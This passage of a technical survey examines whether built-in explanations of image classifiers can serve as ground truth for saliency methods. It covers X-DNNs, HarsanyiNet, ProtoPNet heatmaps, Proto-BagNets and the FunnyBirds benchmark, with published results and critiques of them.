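A more transparent approach is to pick a definition of attribution first, then design a network that makes the attribution easy to compute exactly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, did this for Integrated Gradients, which normally needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation. They wanted to make it faster because some training procedures compute an attribution at every step.

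X-DNNs are networks whose output scales with the input, so that halving every input value halves the output. Removing the biases gives many common ReLU networks this property. The gradient is then the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input, so its average along that line equals the gradient at the input, and Input×Gradient gives Integrated Gradients in one calculation.

A single unit shows what the bias does. The function ReLU(2x − 2) outputs 4 at x = 3. Input×Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6. Integrated Gradients from zero gives 4, because the slope is zero from x = 0 to x = 1. Without the bias, the function is ReLU(2x), the output is 6, and both methods give 6.

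The proof also covers functions whose output grows with a higher power of the input's scale. If multiplying the input by any positive number c multiplies the output by c^k, Integrated Gradients from zero equals Input×Gradient divided by k. The product of two features has k = 2, which is why Input×Gradient gives each feature 6 and Integrated Gradients gives each 3 when the features are 2 and 3.

Hesse and colleagues checked the equality on ImageNet. In the ordinary versions of three networks, Input×Gradient differed greatly from a numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients. In the X-DNNs, the difference almost disappeared, though accuracy was slightly lower.

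| Network | Difference with biases (%) | Difference without biases (%) | Top-5 accuracy with biases (%) | Top-5 accuracy without biases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0 | 1.2 | 79.21 | 78.54 |
| VGG16 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 90.44 | 90.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 92.56 | 91.12 |

The two formulas define the same quantity on an X-DNN, so the remaining 1.2% or less must be numerical error. An X-DNN is therefore a clean test of Integrated Gradients software, and would expose a wrong baseline or a forgotten multiplication. But the test is easy to pass, because the slope never changes along the line. A program that takes only one or two steps will normally get the right answer, and could still be badly wrong on a network with biases.

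The B-cos unit in the worked example scales with its input in the same way. So does a whole network of these units, unless it contains layers that divide by a statistic of the current image. Without such layers, the network's ordinary gradient times the input is an exact reference for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The network's built-in explanation would fail a test against that reference.

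*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a network that computes Shapley values while making its prediction. It breaks the output into interactions, where a group's interaction is what all its members add together beyond what its smaller subgroups already add. In the worked B-cos unit, x₁ alone gives an output of 3, x₂ alone gives 0 and both together give 1.8, so their interaction is 1.8 − 3 − 0 = −1.2. Shapley values split each interaction equally among its members, so x₁ gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and x₂ gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

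An ordinary network doesn't reveal its interactions, but in a HarsanyiNet each hidden unit represents the interaction of one group of features. The computation goes as follows:

1. Each unit reads from a set of earlier units, which training selects. It outputs zero if any of them is zero, so masking a single feature in its group switches it off.
2. The output of the network is a weighted sum of all the units.
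3. To get a feature's Shapley value, take every unit whose group contains the feature, divide the unit's weighted output by the size of the group, and add up the results.

The first step fixes the baseline, because a masked feature must take the value that represents absence, which Chen and colleagues set to zero. For images, a conventional layer first processes the pixels, and the Shapley values belong to positions in that layer's output. They don't show how each value is divided among the pixels that feed into that position.

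Chen and colleagues tested HarsanyiNet's Shapley values on three tabular data sets with 8 to 12 features, where they could also compute the true values by brute force. HarsanyiNet's values were off by about 0.00000002 to 0.00000006 in units of the network's output, which is rounding error. On the same networks, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation that propagates contributions backwards in one pass, had typical errors of 0.70 to 1.31. FastSHAP, another fast approximation, trains a second model to predict the Shapley values and had errors of 0.27 to 0.53. Sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP got closer as they evaluated more masked inputs, but usually needed thousands of evaluations to be reasonably accurate.

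These are real errors, since DeepSHAP and FastSHAP are meant to estimate the same quantity that serves as the reference. But with only twelve features, the tester doesn't need a special network, because brute force can cover all 4,096 subsets for any model. A HarsanyiNet becomes useful when there are too many features for brute force. On CIFAR-10 images it reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for an earlier design that also gives exact Shapley values but is limited to interactions among a few features.

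Neither architecture can test whether its chosen definition is the right one. Chen and colleagues support theirs by pointing out that the Shapley value is the only solution in game theory that satisfies four axioms, including completeness, though they also note that it doesn't come first on every evaluation metric. Integrated Gradients has uniqueness results too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that the original uniqueness claim met counterexamples, then prove that the method is unique within a class of attribution methods under four other sets of axioms. These results don't contradict the Shapley result, because a Shapley value depends only on the outputs with each feature fully present or fully absent, while Integrated Gradients depends on what happens in between. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prefer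 to start from a definition of attribution for very simple functions and build up from there. Different starting definitions lead to different existing methods, so this approach also requires choosing a definition.

Two exact keys can disagree. Consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, so its output at (2, 3) is 2. A ReLU network without biases can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the X-DNN formula applies. It gives (2, 0), because the output changes only with x₁ near this point. The function also returns zero if either feature is zero, like a unit in a HarsanyiNet, so the Shapley values split the 2 equally and give (1, 1). The cosine distance between the two pairs is 0.29. Exact Shapley values would have that error if the first pair were the key, as would exact Integrated Gradients if the second were.

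## Can a prototype network's heatmaps grade saliency methods?

A B-cos network traces its output to the pixels with one of several equally exact formulas. Prototype networks instead compare parts of an image with examples from the training data. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They wanted it to identify a bird much as an ornithologist might, by pointing to a head or a wing that looks typical of the species.

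ProtoPNet also produces heatmaps showing where in the image it found each match. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim and colleagues proposed these heatmaps as the reference for testing attribution methods and compared eight methods against them. The test's value depends on how well the heatmaps describe what ProtoPNet computes.

### How ProtoPNet computes a class score

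ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary image network, called its backbone, which turn a 224 × 224-pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each 128 to 512 numbers long. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Later tests of ProtoPNet also use this collection.

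The rest of the computation has four steps:

1. For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² to the vector at every grid position.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.
3. It keeps only the highest similarity in the grid as that prototype's score, an operation known as max pooling.
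4. For each class, it multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the class's logit, with no constant left over.

In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 on a head prototype for that species and 4.392 on a wing prototype. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes. At these starting weights, the two scores would add 10.891 to the woodpecker logit.

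Training has three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes together, with penalties that draw each image towards the prototypes of its own class and away from those of other classes. The second, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same class, which gives every prototype a real image that a user can look at. The third adjusts the weights in step 4 and pushes those for other classes' prototypes towards zero. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes.

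Step 4 is an additive model whose features are the prototype scores, so its output decomposes exactly into a contribution from each prototype. But saliency methods score pixels, so comparing them with ProtoPNet requires a way to trace a prototype's score back to the pixels that produced it.

### A grid position is not a place in the image

For each prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and displays it as a heatmap. It then draws a box around the hottest 5% of the pixels. Chen and colleagues say their explanations differ from post-hoc ones because the network uses them during classification. The network does use the similarity scores to classify, but it doesn't use the enlarged map.

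Enlarging the map assumes that the vector in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. Each grid position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, but its receptive field in a ResNet-50 backbone is 427 pixels wide (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024, *This actually looks like that*). That is nearly twice the width of the photograph, so a vector in one corner of the grid can depend on pixels in the opposite corner.

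Max pooling removes another safeguard because it discards the position of the best match. For example, suppose a strip of four pixels has the values 0, 5, 0 and 0, and a prototype matches the value 5. One network copies each pixel straight into its grid. A second network shifts each pixel one place to the right, which a convolution can easily do, so its grid reads 0, 0, 5, 0. Both networks find a perfect match and give the same score, so the classification loss does not penalise the shift. However, the first network's heatmap correctly highlights pixel 2, while the second's highlights pixel 3, whose value in the input is 0.

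Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) report in *SIC* that an earlier theoretical analysis, *Keep the Faith*, came to the same conclusion, showing that ProtoPNets with deep convolutional backbones cannot guarantee that locations in the grid correspond to locations in the image. The result also applies to several related networks, including ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. However, a heatmap without this guarantee might still be roughly right in practice.

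### Eight methods on images of lymph nodes

Amorim and colleagues used PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 images of lymph node tissue, each 96 pixels wide. The task is to tell whether the tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. They trained an ordinary network and a ProtoPNet on each of three backbones (ResNet18, ResNet152 and DenseNet121). Their ProtoPNets averaged the top 5% of similarities for each prototype instead of keeping only the highest.

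They then ran eight attribution methods on the ordinary networks: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME, GradientShap, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. GradientShap approximates SHAP with gradients. Deconvolution runs the network's layers in reverse to map activity back onto the image. Guided backpropagation combines deconvolution with the gradient by removing the negative values of either.

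For each backbone, they compared every saliency map with the ProtoPNet's heatmaps for four prototypes, using ten measures of overlap. They ranked the eight methods on each measure and averaged the ten ranks, so a method that came first on every measure would score 1. The table shows their published results, averaged over the four prototypes.

| Method | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | ResNet18 | All three |
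|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Deconvolution | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| GradientShap | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| LIME | 5.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Amorim and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad and occlusion overlap most with ProtoPNet, and deconvolution and LIME least. The averages support the claim about SmoothGrad and occlusion, which rank in the top two on every backbone. Only the DenseNet121 results support the claim about deconvolution. It ranks third on ResNet18, and over all three backbones it ranks above guided backpropagation and GradientShap.

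Results for individual prototypes vary more. SmoothGrad's average rank was 2.2 for two of the DenseNet121 prototypes but 5.0 for one of the ResNet152 prototypes. On that prototype, only LIME ranked worse, and deconvolution ranked better, at 3.6.

The study treats two methods as significantly different if their average ranks differ by more than 2.949. This threshold appears to be too low. The test it uses, the Nemenyi test, sets the threshold at

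q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of rankings, and q comes from a table. For eight methods at the 5% level, q is 3.031, so with ten rankings the threshold is 3.32. The published figure equals the table's q for seven methods, before multiplication by the square root. On DenseNet121, the paper reports that SmoothGrad differs significantly from both deconvolution and LIME on all four prototypes. With a threshold of 3.32, that holds for only two of them.

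Correcting the threshold would not fix a more basic problem with N, which is the number of overlap measures. The test assumes that the ten measures give independent rankings, but the rankings all come from the same maps, and several of the measures are closely related. Three are versions of the area under the ROC curve, and two are the average squared error and the average absolute error. If all ten were copies of one measure, the methods' average ranks would be exactly 1 to 8, and the first method would test as significantly better than the fifth based on a single ranking.

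The prototypes aren't independent repetitions either. On DenseNet121, the first two prototypes gave identical average ranks for all eight methods, and the other two differed by 0.1 for one method. That leaves three backbones with one pair of trained networks each. SmoothGrad and occlusion did well on all three, but three pairs are too few for a significance test. Retraining each pair with several random seeds would give a much better idea of how stable the ranking is.

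### Why might SmoothGrad and occlusion agree with ProtoPNet?

If SmoothGrad and occlusion do overlap more with ProtoPNet's heatmaps, Amorim and colleagues would take this as a sign that these two methods are more faithful. But the saliency maps describe the ordinary networks rather than the ProtoPNets that the heatmaps describe. Although the ordinary networks served as base models for the ProtoPNets, training a ProtoPNet also changes the backbone, so a faithful saliency map for one network can differ from a faithful heatmap for the other.

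To connect the two, the study shows that each ordinary network and its ProtoPNet make the same prediction for 95% to 97% of the test images. High accuracy alone makes this much agreement almost inevitable. On DenseNet121, the ProtoPNet was right on 98.1% of the images and the ordinary network on 97.5%. With two classes, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they had to agree on at least 95.6% of the images. Even identical predictions can rest on different contributions, as the models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ showed.

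A saliency map also explains the score for a class, while a ProtoPNet heatmap shows the similarity to one prototype. If a class score depends on three prototypes that match three regions, a perfect saliency map for the class covers all three regions and fits none of the three heatmaps well. Several of the saliency methods also give negative scores to tissue that counts against cancer, whereas a ProtoPNet similarity is always positive.

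Smoothness offers a simpler explanation of the ranking. ProtoPNet's heatmaps are enlargements of a coarse grid, so they consist of soft blobs, and a blurred saliency map can match a blob better than an exact one can. Suppose that only the fifth of nine pixels matters:

| Map | Scores for the nine pixels | Correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, enlarged from a coarse grid | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
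| Exact saliency map | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| Blurred saliency map, centred on the wrong pixel | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 |

The blurred map scores better on correlation, one of the ten measures, although its peak is in the wrong place. Amorim and colleagues partly concede the point, suggesting that the smoothness of ProtoPNet's maps may be one reason for their results. They describe SmoothGrad's maps as less fine-grained than those of other gradient methods, and occlusion scores whole regions at a time. A control that ignores the network, such as a blurred copy of the image, would show how much overlap smoothness alone can produce.

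Running the eight methods on the ProtoPNets themselves, with one prototype's score as the output to explain, would remove the mismatches in network and quantity. It would not fix the smoothness problem, and the result would still depend on whether the heatmaps are right.

### What the network finds similar may not look similar

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They took photographs where ProtoPNet had sensibly matched a prototype, such as a head, to the same part of the bird. They added noise designed to move the best match somewhere absurd, such as the stomach. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to see.

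They ran this attack on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying the five best-matching prototypes in each, and counted a success if the attack moved the match for at least one of the five. It succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

These numbers are stronger evidence against reading the explanation as "this head looks like that head" than against reading the heatmap as a record of the computation. After the attack, the vector at the stomach's position is closer to the prototype than the vector at the head's position, and the heatmap shows this correctly. A saliency method that highlighted the stomach would also be correct.

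In their other experiment, they used a more ordinary kind of interference, applying strong JPEG compression to all images of 100 of the 200 species before training. The trained networks correctly classified 80% to 82% of test images compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% of the uncompressed originals. The networks had clearly learned to use traces of the compression. On a compressed photograph, ProtoPNet reported a strong match between some part of the bird and a prototype, with no hint that the match depended on the compression. When Hoffmann and colleagues fed in the original photograph, which looks almost the same, the similarity dropped sharply.

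The JPEG result shows a limit that prototype heatmaps share with saliency maps. Both show where the evidence is, but not which property of that region the network responded to. If a ProtoPNet heatmap and a saliency map both highlight the wing, they agree perfectly, but neither shows that the network responded to compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried remedies. Adding adversarial noise to the training images cut the attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Compressing a random half of the training images reduced accuracy much less, leaving it at 76% to 78% on the original photographs. The similarities also varied less between the compressed and uncompressed versions, although some of the problem remained.

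### Pixels outside the box can change the match

Changing the image only where the heatmap is cold directly tests the heatmap's location. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, did this for four prototype networks. For each test photograph, they found the best-matching prototype and drew a box around the hottest 10% of its heatmap. They then searched for the change to the pixels outside the box that would most reduce the match. If the match depended only on what was inside the box, no such change would affect it.

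On a standard ProtoPNet, the changes reduced the similarity by 23.7% on average and lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. The box also moved, and its overlap with the original box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) was 76%. On photographs of cars, similarity fell by 28.4%.

Sacha and colleagues also proposed a repair. During training, they pass each image through the network a second time with everything outside the hot region masked, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They combine this with masking augmentation, which covers random rectangles of the training images. The table gives their results on bird photographs for each network as originally designed and for its best repaired version. (TesNet compares directions instead of distances, and ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes.)

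| Network | Version | Shift of the box (%) | Similarity lost (%) | Accuracy before changes (%) | Accuracy after changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Original | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet | Repaired | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | Original | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet | Repaired | 9.0 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | Original | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
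| ProtoPool | Repaired | 30.0 | 8.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | Original | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree | Repaired | 20.7 | 1.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

The search looks for the most damaging change, so 23.7% measures how much influence pixels outside the box can have. They may have less influence in an ordinary photograph. Still, this is a serious failure for a heatmap meant to serve as ground truth, and a BagNet's design prevents it.

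The repair works well for ProtoPNet without reducing its accuracy, although the second pass lengthens training by about 40%. It helps ProtoPool little. Even in the best cases, the repair only reduces an influence that the architecture still permits, and a stronger search might find more of it. Receptive field size also seems to matter. The original ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% of its similarity when it used a VGG16 backbone, which has a narrower field.

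### A post-hoc method beats the built-in heatmap

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared the built-in heatmap with attribution methods applied to the same prototype network. Amorim and colleagues could have run a similar test using the heatmap as the reference, whereas this study evaluated it alongside the attribution methods.

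The output to explain was the similarity at the best-matching position. The methods compared included SmoothGrad multiplied by the input and Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam and colleagues developed to fix ProtoPNet's heatmaps. PRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with an added rule for the layer that computes similarities. A random map served as the control.

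For each method, they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in small steps, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity remained. In a 224-pixel photograph, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one of the 49 grid squares. The table shows the share that remained, averaged over all the steps, for matches in test images. A lower number means the method found pixels that mattered more.

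| Network and images | Built-in heatmap | SmoothGrad × input | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with VGG19, birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet50, birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet50, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree with ResNet50, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree with ResNet50, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

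The built-in heatmap ranked below both SmoothGrad and PRP in every row, and for ProtoTree on birds it was barely better than the random map. By this measure, SmoothGrad locates the evidence more accurately than the built-in heatmap, so a test that uses the heatmap as ground truth would penalize SmoothGrad for being more accurate.

These results call for caution because the scores vary widely from image to image, with standard deviations of around 0.2 to 0.3, and the gap is small for the ProtoPNets on birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues trained those on photographs cropped to the bird, which leaves less background for a heatmap to highlight by mistake. Blacking out pixels also creates unnatural images, so they stopped at 2%.

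They then checked how often the highlighted patch missed the bird, meaning that less than 5% of the patch overlapped with it. With ProtoTree's own heatmaps, 51.9% of the patches in test images seemed to show background, compared with 0.5% with PRP. Someone auditing ProtoTree with its built-in explanation would conclude that it often identifies birds by their background, and would probably be wrong. Annotators drew the birds' outlines, so this comparison alone could reward methods that favour objects over backgrounds. The result is convincing because PRP also did best on the deletion test for the same networks.

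Nauta and Seifert also cite an experiment in which Gautam and colleagues started from a random image and added the pixels that each method ranked as most relevant to a prototype. Similarity to the prototype rose faster with PRP's pixels than with those from the original heatmap. Nauta and Seifert therefore recommend PRP for showing prototypes. Xu-Darme and colleagues argue that even with better heatmaps, prototype networks with convolutional backbones aren't currently self-explanatory by nature, because neither the location of a match nor its meaning is guaranteed.

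PRP improves the explanation but makes the result less suitable as a reference, because PRP is an attribution method applied to a finished network. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to Input×Gradient on ReLU networks. A reference made with PRP would therefore probably favour methods built on similar rules, and it would no longer come from the architecture itself.

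### Can a different backbone make the heatmaps exact?

Djoumessi and colleagues addressed this problem in Proto-BagNets by replacing ProtoPNet's backbone with a BagNet, so each grid position depends only on a patch 33 pixels wide. They trained the network to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans 496 pixels wide. The network had five prototypes for each of its two classes, and each prototype's score was the average of its five best matches.

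The enlarged heatmap was still misleading on this network. A box around its hottest 5% covered almost the entire retina because the matches were scattered across the scan. Djoumessi and colleagues instead draw a box around the exact 33-pixel patch behind each match.

To check that the network relies only on these patches, the researchers masked everything except the five best matches for each prototype and ran the network again. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.992. The architecture guarantees much of this result. The mask leaves the matching patches intact, so their similarities can't change, and a prototype's score could only rise if a partly masked patch happened to match even better. The test therefore shows only that masking rarely created such matches.

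Removing the patches that matched disease prototypes was a more informative check. In scans with drusen, this lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average. An ophthalmologist also marked the drusen in 40 test scans, and 84% of the patches that matched disease prototypes contained drusen.

The small patches made Proto-BagNet less accurate. On 498 test scans, it was 96.8% accurate (about 16 errors), while an ordinary ProtoPNet was 99.8% accurate (about one error). The design suits drusen because they are small enough to fit inside a patch. It would work much less well for a disease that shows only in the overall shape of the retina.

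Wolf and colleagues built their network, SIC, on a B-cos backbone. SIC compares the whole image with a few typical training images of each class, and the B-cos weights trace each similarity back to individual pixels. The researchers rate ProtoPNet's explanations as unfaithful and SIC's as faithful, because they can prove that SIC's satisfy six axioms, including completeness. SIC fixes the misplaced heatmap, but like any B-cos network, it follows one of several attribution conventions.

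### Max pooling leaves more than one right answer

Even with exact patches, there is more than one way to divide a prototype's score among them. Suppose a prototype represents a car's wheel and the photograph shows two wheels, with similarities of 5 and 4.9. Each similarity depends only on its own wheel, nothing else in the image matches the prototype, and covering a wheel reduces its similarity to zero. Max pooling gives the prototype a score of 5.

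| Method | Wheel 1 | Wheel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | 5 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Match that the network kept | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Occlusion, one wheel at a time | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values | 2.55 | 2.45 | 5 |

The heatmap highlights both wheels almost equally, although the score came from the first one alone. Shapley values also divide the score almost equally between them. Occlusion assigns little importance to either wheel, because the other can take its place. Nauta and Seifert warn about this effect in deletion tests and recommend removing every patch that closely resembles the prototype, not just the best match. A BagNet avoids this ambiguity because it averages its patch scores.

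A tester could bypass a Proto-BagNet's pooling by explaining the similarity at one fixed position, but that amounts to the single-patch check that an ordinary BagNet allows without prototypes.

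## Do built-in explanations predict what happens when the image is changed?

Several attributions were correct for the photograph with two wheels because each measured something different. An experiment can directly measure one of these quantities, the drop in the output when part of the image is removed. The tester removes one part at a time, records the change in the output, and compares the changes with the explanation's scores. If a heatmap gives a bird's wing a score of 5 and its beak a score of 1, removing the wing should lower the class score more than removing the beak.

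This experiment can test both built-in and post-hoc explanations because it doesn't assume that the built-in explanation is correct. If a network's built-in explanation predicts the effects of changing the image worse than a post-hoc method does on the same network, it is hard to justify judging the method against that explanation.

### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Removing a wing from a photograph usually means painting over it, which leaves a patch unlike anything in the training images. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by rendering cartoon birds from 3D models, so a part can be removed by rendering the scene again without it. Every bird has a neutral body and five parts (beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail). The parts vary in shape and colour, and the dataset uses 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations, chosen at random, as its species. It has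 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

They also trained the networks on incomplete birds. In half of the training images, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five. If the remaining parts matched several species, the training target gave those species equal probability. The networks had therefore been trained on birds without wings before the test removed any.

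To compare different kinds of explanation, the benchmark converts each one into an importance score for every part and a list of the parts that count as important. For a heatmap, a part's importance is the sum of the pixel scores inside its outline, and the list contains every part whose share of the total exceeds a threshold. For ProtoPNet, the benchmark multiplies each match's similarity by its weight for the class and assigns the result to every pixel in the box around the match. It then adds the boxes together and sums the pixel values within each part.

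The benchmark's correctness measure is the closest to the experiment described above. It uses the rank correlation ρ between each part's importance score and the drop in the logit when that part is removed. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, so a perfect ranking scores 1, a random one averages 0.5, and a reversed one scores 0.

Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different classes differ in the right way. The tester picks two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the image, with no overlap between the pairs. The explanation for each species should give more weight to that species' pair than the other explanation does. Random heatmaps would again score about 0.5.

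The benchmark's third measure, completeness, checks whether the listed parts are enough to identify the species, whether the prediction stays the same when only those parts remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. To stop explanations from listing every part, it also penalizes listed parts whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. This measure is unrelated to the other property called completeness, which requires scores to add up to the output.

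### Built-in explanations have no clear lead on FunnyBirds

The table gives the published scores for the four built-in explanations, followed by post-hoc methods on an ordinary ResNet-50. (RISE shows the network many randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average output when it is visible.)

| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
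| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet (later corrected) | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

BagNet has the highest mean. Hesse and colleagues suggest this is because BagNet processes pixels more independently, which suits an explanation that gives each pixel its own score. The B-cos map predicts the effect of removing parts better than any post-hoc method does on the ResNet-50. But the post-hoc methods' correctness scores vary widely across three ordinary backbones, so they depend heavily on the network.

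| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first on ResNet-50 but third on the other two backbones. RISE on the vision transformer scores higher than BagNet, and both Grad-CAM and RISE beat the B-cos map on two of the three backbones. Some of these differences are too small to interpret. When Hesse and colleagues trained networks a second time, correctness changed by up to 0.03, so the order on ResNet-50 could easily change.

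Calculating Integrated Gradients exactly didn't make it a much better guide to what happens when a part is removed. An X-DNN's built-in explanation equals Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, and its correctness is 0.60, compared with 0.59 for approximate Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. Both scores correspond to a rank correlation of only about 0.2.

LIME's mean of only 0.3 on every backbone is weak evidence of its quality, because the benchmark entered zeros for correctness and contrastivity. Those measures did not apply because the benchmark had reduced LIME's output to a map of important and unimportant pixels, without importance scores. On completeness, the only measure that did apply, LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91.

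The benchmark also omits the comparison that matters most for choosing a reference, which is whether Integrated Gradients predicts the effect of removing a part better or worse than the B-cos map does on a B-cos network. It tested the post-hoc methods only on ordinary networks.

### ProtoPNet's low score came from a coding error

A correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so ProtoPNet's explanations tended to rank the parts backwards. Hesse and colleagues attributed the result to poor localisation and to similarities that make no sense to people. But a heatmap that highlighted random places would score about 0.5, so poor localisation alone can't easily explain a score this low.

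Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, first attributed ProtoPNet's poor result to the way its explanations were drawn. The benchmark had used heatmaps for other networks but filled boxes for ProtoPNet, and these boxes sometimes covered almost the whole bird. They replaced the boxes with a sum of ProtoPNet's similarity maps, each multiplied by its prototype's weight for the class. In their own reimplementation, correctness was 0.73.

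One of their examples shows how the choice of map affects the score. For one bird, the true ranks of the foot, beak, eye, wing and tail were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The boxes gave 4, 2, 3, 5 and 1, and the similarity maps gave 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4. With five parts, ρ is 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of the squared rank differences. That sum is 26 for the boxes, so their ρ is −0.3 and their correctness is 0.35. It is 10 for the similarity maps, so their ρ is 0.5 and their correctness is 0.75.

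After the original code became public, however, Opłatek and colleagues found an error in it that accounted for most of the problem. They published corrected results as an erratum:

| Measure | Boxes, as published | Boxes, error fixed | Similarity maps, error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Overlap with parts that suffice | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
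| Same class when only listed parts remain | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Different class when listed parts disappear | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Leaving out unimportant parts | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Fixing the error raised correctness by 0.51, while replacing the boxes added only 0.08. The similarity maps score lower on three of the four completeness measures because they mark fewer parts as important. A box that covers the whole bird marks every part as important, so no part is removed and the prediction stays the same.

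With the similarity maps, ProtoPNet's correctness is higher than BagNet's, even though BagNet's heatmap is exact for each patch and ProtoPNet's architecture doesn't guarantee that a match lies where the heatmap shows it. The benchmark can miss a misplaced match because it only ranks five parts, and a slightly misplaced heatmap can still rank them correctly. The result also depends on the backbone. In the reimplementation, the similarity maps' correctness was 0.73 with a ResNet-50 but no better than chance with a VGG19 (0.48) or a DenseNet-169 (0.49).

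The erratum covers only the measures in the table. In a separate check, Hesse and colleagues found that 26.3% of the patches ProtoPNet highlighted in test images touched no part of the bird. The patch and its prototype showed at least one part in common in only 510 of 1,000 cases.

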